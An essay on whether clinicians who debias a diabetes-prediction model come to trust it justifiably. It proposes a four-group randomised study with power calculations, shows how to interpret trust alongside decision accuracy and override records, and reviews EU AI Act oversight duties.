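Doctors may trust an explanation because it matches what they already know, even if it misrepresents the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately describes what influenced the model. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that plausible but unfaithful explanations can be dangerous because they can lead people to trust a system without good reason.

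*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested how 22 doctors and 22 computer science students responded to such explanations. Participants looked at chest X-rays and decided whether to recommend or reject models that distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung. The researchers invented the models and told participants that each was 97% accurate. Each explanation highlighted either a medically relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one, and came with a score showing whether it was faithful to the model.

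Doctors tended to recommend models whose explanations highlighted the right part of the lung, whether or not the explanation was faithful. Students tended to rely on the faithfulness score, though not all of the results for students were significant. When the researchers taught the students to tell male butterflies from female ones, the students also began to favour explanations that matched their new knowledge.

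The task was artificial, and recommending a model is closer to an intention than to an attitude of trust. But the result matters for debiasing because clinicians edit artificial records to match their own expectations. If they all believe thin patients have low blood pressure, the retrained model may learn the same rule. They might then trust the model more because it agrees with them, even if the rule is wrong for some patients.

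### How debiasing could lead to overtrust

Debiasing can also give clinicians false confidence if it fixes one problem and leaves others hidden. In an invented example, 100 patients in the training data have poor access to blood tests. Twenty of them have diabetes, but only 10 have been diagnosed, so the data list the other 10 as healthy. A doctor notices that the group is small and uses CTGAN to generate 400 more records. CTGAN copies the existing pattern and labels about 40 of the new patients as diabetic, but the true number in such a group would be about 80.

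The group's representation rate rises fivefold, assuming the group remains smaller than the largest one, but the model still learns to predict half as much diabetes as the group has. Its measured accuracy might improve too, because the test records are missing diagnoses in the same way. The doctor would then see two better scores and might reasonably believe she had made the model fair to these patients.

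A rising accuracy score could also increase trust by itself, but the evidence is weak. In the steering experiment, final accuracy did not correlate significantly with trust, and in the debiasing experiment, trust rose even though the data quality score on the same screen fell. Participants may have ignored that score or cared more about accuracy.

Clinicians might also trust a model more because they are proud of having improved it. The experiments with textbook passages are not evidence of this, because even people who corrected nothing thought the system was improving. To test it properly, researchers could show two clinicians the same improved model and tell only one of them that her edits had produced it.

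| Possible cause of overtrust | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Fixing one bias while others remain | Not with clinicians who debiased a model |
| A rising accuracy score | Only indirectly, through correlations in the steering experiment |
| Pride in one's own corrections | Not with clinicians |
| A false feeling of understanding | With loan predictions and laypeople; in debiasing, only through correlations measured after the task |
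| Agreement between the model and the clinician's beliefs | With invented models and doctors, but not after debiasing |

### Do clinicians need to understand the mechanism?

Some researchers argue that understanding matters less than evidence that a tool works. Kelly distinguishes intrinsic trust, which comes from finding a model's output interpretable and consistent with clinical reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence of its performance. He thinks interpretability encourages clinicians to try a tool, but that hospitals should decide whether to adopt it based on evidence of its performance.

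Clinicians already trust many treatments more than they understand them. Doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials have shown that it relieves pain, although researchers still debate exactly how. *From Algorithm to Bedside* applies similar reasoning to AI in a list of seven questions for clinicians. The questions include whether the developers studied similar patients, how the tool compares with existing care and what happens when it is wrong, but not how the model computes its answer.

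The experiments with wrong advice support this view. Explanations did little to help clinicians recover from a biased model, and they did not significantly change the sonographers' trust. This casts some doubt on Kelly's claim that explanations encourage engagement, although ten people are too few to settle the matter.

But evidence of performance comes from past patients, and the next patient may be different. Understanding the model could help a doctor recognize such a patient. A doctor who knows that the diabetes model was trained on data from Chinese adults, few of them young, has a reason to doubt its prediction for a 24-year-old from another population. She needs to know about the training data for this, but not how LightGBM combines its decision trees.

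Debiasing also complicates the comparison with drugs. A drug's composition stays the same after its trials, but retraining changes a model. If clinicians debias a model after a hospital has tested it, the test results no longer apply to the version in use. A clinician who remembers those results and knows that colleagues have since improved the data could feel reassured by both, without any evidence about the new model.

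For everyday use, clinicians therefore need good evidence of a model's performance more than they need to understand how it works, but they also need to know which patients that evidence covers. Debiasing could teach them this by showing them which groups of patients have little data. The experiments did not test whether it does, because participants never used the retrained model to make decisions about patients. The 19 people who scored well on representation bias may have become more careful with under-represented patients, or they may have assumed they had solved the problem.

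## How can a study or a hospital tell whether a rise in trust is justified?

A rise in trust is justified if the model deserves more trust than clinicians gave it before. A questionnaire measures only what clinicians think, so a study or a hospital also has to measure how well the model performs and whether clinicians notice when it is wrong. None of the debiasing and steering experiments measured all of this, and none had a group that did not change the data. A larger randomised study could take all these measurements and include such a group.

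### Four groups of clinicians

All the clinicians would watch the same videos about representation bias, practise with the debiasing tool for ten minutes and then rate their trust in the diabetes model. Measuring trust at that point keeps the effect of the videos, and much of the effect of getting used to the software, out of the later comparison. The researchers would then randomly assign each clinician to one of four groups for the next 30 minutes.

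- The debiasing group generates and corrects artificial records of patients under 30, and the tool retrains the model on them.
- The watching group sees recordings of the debiasing group's sessions, including the charts and accuracy scores. Each watcher gets a different recording, so both groups see the same improvements.
- The sham group does the same editing, but the tool discards the edits, retrains the model on the original data and shows the true, unchanged accuracy.
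- The resting group reads about something unrelated.

The sham task involves some deception, which the researchers could reduce by telling everyone at the start that the tool will use only some people's edits, and explaining afterwards whose edits it used. An unchanged score would not reveal the sham, because 11 of the 35 participants in the original debiasing experiment also finished with the accuracy they started with.

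| Comparison | What only the debiasing group had | Explanations ruled out if its trust rises more |
|---|---|---|
| Debiasing and resting | The whole session | Answering the same questions twice; recovering from the videos |
| Debiasing and watching | Making the edits | Studying the charts; seeing the accuracy score rise |
| Debiasing and sham | A model that changes | Effort; practice with the tool; a general wish to please the researchers |

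No comparison rules out pride, because only the debiasing group both does the work and sees it succeed.

Comparing all four groups would also help explain why trust rose. If it rose equally in the debiasing and watching groups but not in the other two, clinicians would be responding to the improved model or its score, and a hospital might get the same effect by showing staff the test results. If it rose equally in the debiasing and sham groups but not among the watchers, working on a model would raise trust even when the work achieved nothing, which would be a good reason to doubt the trust scores.

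### What to measure

Researchers should use the full 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, with its original wording, as the main measure of trust. Unlike the three-item short form, it includes items on integrity and harm, which matter in research on bias. The researchers should average the trust and distrust items separately, and name the trust average as their main result before they collect data. They should also report that average without the familiarity item, because half an hour with the tool would probably raise that item's score.

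Clinicians should take a test of understanding before and after the session, with different questions of equal difficulty. In the steering experiment, Bhattacharya and colleagues let participants consult the dashboard during the test, so the scores partly reflected how well people could look things up. Closing the dashboard during the test would avoid this. The test should cover representation bias and the model's behaviour. Clinicians should also rate their own understanding both times, to show whether their confidence grew faster than their knowledge.

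Workload is also worth measuring because, if the sham group is much more frustrated than the debiasing group, frustration could explain a difference in trust between them. Bhattacharya and colleagues measured workload after the debiasing task with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that rates six aspects of a task, such as effort and frustration, from 0 to 20. Mental demand, effort and frustration were slightly elevated.

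The most important addition is a set of new patients. Suppose each clinician judges 40 real patients whose outcomes the researchers know, 20 under the age of 30 and 20 older. The model is wrong for eight patients in each age group. For each patient, the clinician decides, sees the model's advice and decides again.

The errors among younger patients test whether debiasing creates false confidence. Suppose both groups accepted three of the eight wrong recommendations for older patients, but for younger patients the resting group accepted three of eight and the debiasing group accepted five. The debiasing group would then have become less alert to errors in the patients whose data they had corrected.

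All four groups need to see the same advice, or differences between the models would be mixed up with differences between the clinicians. The researchers could run a pilot study to find patients for whom retraining almost never changes the model's answer, and use those patients. They should also collect the trust ratings before this task and give no feedback during it, because a model that is wrong 40% of the time would soon make people suspicious.

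Yes-or-no decisions miss smaller changes of mind, so clinicians could also estimate each patient's risk before and after seeing the model's estimate. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* used a suitable measure, weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model's estimate as a share of the original gap between the two estimates. A doctor who moves from 20% to 30% when the model's estimate is 40% has a weight of advice of 0.5. In that study, clinicians' average weight was 0.65 when they saw only the model's predictions. A high weight is good only if the model's estimates are better than the clinician's own.

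The researchers would test each retrained model on records that no participant had seen, and report its accuracy separately for younger and older patients. Six weeks later, they would repeat the trust questionnaire and give the clinicians another set of patients, because a rise in trust that disappears within six weeks would matter little to a hospital. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that researchers usually rely on short-term measures.

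### How many clinicians?

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to detect and on the study's power, which is the chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. The calculations here use 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level. For a before-and-after study of one group, the number of people is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² + 1.96² ÷ 2

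The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The effect, d, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes. The last term corrects for estimating that standard deviation from the sample. For the standardised rise of 0.42 in the debiasing experiment, n = 44.4 + 1.9 = 46.3, so the study needs 47 people.

Comparing the changes in two groups takes more people, because chance affects both averages:

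n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² + 1.96² ÷ 4

A difference of 0.42 gives 88.9 + 1.0 = 89.9, or 90 people per group. All the existing experiments were smaller than this.

| Experiment | Participants | Needed to detect 0.42 | Smallest effect it had an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing | 35, before and after | 47 | 0.49 |
| Manual and automated steering | 37 per group | 90 per group | 0.66 |
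| *EXMOS* | 18 to 27 per group | 90 per group | 0.8 to 0.9 |

The study needs at least 360 clinicians, with 90 in each of four groups. If the researchers compare the debiasing group with each of the other three and apply a Bonferroni correction, they need about 120 per group, or 480 in total. If a fifth of the participants drop out before the follow-up, the researchers have to recruit 600 to end up with 480.

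The true difference may also be smaller than 0.42, because some of that rise may have had nothing to do with debiasing. If the control group's trust rose by 0.21, the difference would be 0.21, and the study would need 357 people per group, roughly four times as many as for a difference of 0.42.

The patient cases need a separate calculation. If each group has 90 clinicians and each clinician sees eight wrong recommendations about younger patients, each group makes 720 decisions on wrong advice. Decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike, so if their correlation is 0.2, the 720 decisions carry about as much information as 720 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.2) = 300 independent ones. That is enough to detect a rise in the acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to about 61%, but the study could miss a smaller rise that is still harmful.

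Finding 600 clinicians and checking their licences, as Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend for future studies, would probably be harder than paying them. The researchers paid participants in the debiasing experiment $25 an hour. At that rate, 600 people for two hours each would cost $30,000 before the recruitment website's fees.

### How to read the results

The invented results below are for 100 patients under 30. Before debiasing, clinicians rate their trust at 4.6 out of 7, and the model is right for 75 patients. The clinicians follow 60 of the 75 correct recommendations and reject 15 of the 25 wrong ones, so they make the right decision for 75 patients.

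| | Model better: right for 85 patients | Model no better: right for 75 patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust rises to 5.0** | Follow 77 of 85 correct recommendations and reject 9 of 15 wrong ones: 86 right decisions. The rise looks justified. | Follow 63 of 75 correct recommendations and reject 10 of 25 wrong ones: 73 right decisions. This suggests overtrust. |
| **Trust falls to 4.2** | Follow 51 of 85 correct recommendations and reject 12 of 15 wrong ones: 63 right decisions. This suggests undertrust. | Follow 60 of 75 correct recommendations and reject 20 of 25 wrong ones: 80 right decisions. The fall looks justified. |

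The clinicians in the bottom right cell make better decisions even though the model has not improved and they trust it less. They may have noticed that the training data included few young patients, and now check the model's advice for these patients more carefully. A researcher who looked only at trust scores would count this as a failure.

A study or hospital cannot tell whether a rise in trust is justified just by checking whether the model also improved. Clinicians who trusted a good model too little at the start could be right to trust it more, even if debiasing did not improve it. A trust score of 5 out of 7 also does not correspond to any particular accuracy, so one scale cannot be converted into the other. The study or hospital therefore has to count how many decisions clinicians get right to tell whether a change in trust helped.

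Because the study includes more errors than the model normally makes, the researchers can't simply count right decisions in the 40 cases. They should calculate how often clinicians follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, then apply both rates to the model's normal accuracy for that group, as in the table.

### What a hospital can do with trust scores

A hospital can rarely run a four-group experiment, but it can collect similar evidence from everyday use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* recommends combining trust ratings with records of what clinicians do, such as overriding the AI's advice, and checks on whether the advice was right. Suppose clinicians at one hospital give the diabetes model an average trust score of 5.6 out of 7, and the hospital later reviews 1,000 of the model's recommendations.

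| Patients | Recommendations | Wrong | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and over | 900 | 45 (5%) | 54 (6%) |
| Under 30 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| **All** | 1,000 | 65 (6.5%) | 59 (5.9%) |

Clinicians overrode five recommendations for younger patients, so they accepted at least 15 of the 20 wrong ones in that group. The overall figures don't show this, because across all patients clinicians overrode the model about as often as it was wrong. Clinicians' trust scores can't reflect errors they haven't noticed, so a high score doesn't prove that a tool is safe.

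The figures for small groups are imprecise. With 20 errors in 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 13% to 29%. Some errors may also be missing from the records. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient won't develop diabetes and the doctor agrees, the patient may never get the blood test that would reveal the error. The hospital could look for such errors by testing a random sample of patients, whatever the model predicts.

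Trust scores can still prompt a hospital to investigate. If trust suddenly falls on one ward, staff may have noticed a fault that the performance figures don't yet show. If trust is low but the model performs well for every group, the hospital should find out whether the tool is awkward to use or staff haven't seen the test results. Managers should not make high trust a target, because that would encourage staff to give high ratings.

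If clinicians edit the training data, the hospital should treat each retrained model as a new one and test it before anyone uses it on patients. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend that other clinicians approve such changes and that the software keep earlier versions, so the hospital can undo a change that makes the model worse.

### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, the company that supplies a high-risk AI system must enable the people who oversee it to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The company must also help them stay alert to automation bias.

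The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For a model that predicts the onset of diabetes, six months is too short to find out whether many of the predictions were right.

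Neither article requires anyone to measure trust, and people who know about automation bias can still be affected by it. Wrong advice appears to have misled even some of the trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law puts the duty mainly on suppliers, does too little about how design and working conditions cause the bias, and will be hard to enforce. A test with known errors, like the patient cases in the proposed study, would give a hospital stronger evidence than a signed training record.

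As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, they start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education, they start on 2 December 2027. The technical standards that would help suppliers show compliance are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

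The rules for medical AI could change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making medical device law the main framework for these tools, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. The European Parliament planned to vote on the revision of that law in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

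The US Food and Drug Administration has published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. One of them concerns how well the clinician and the AI perform together, which neither a trust score nor the model's accuracy alone can measure.
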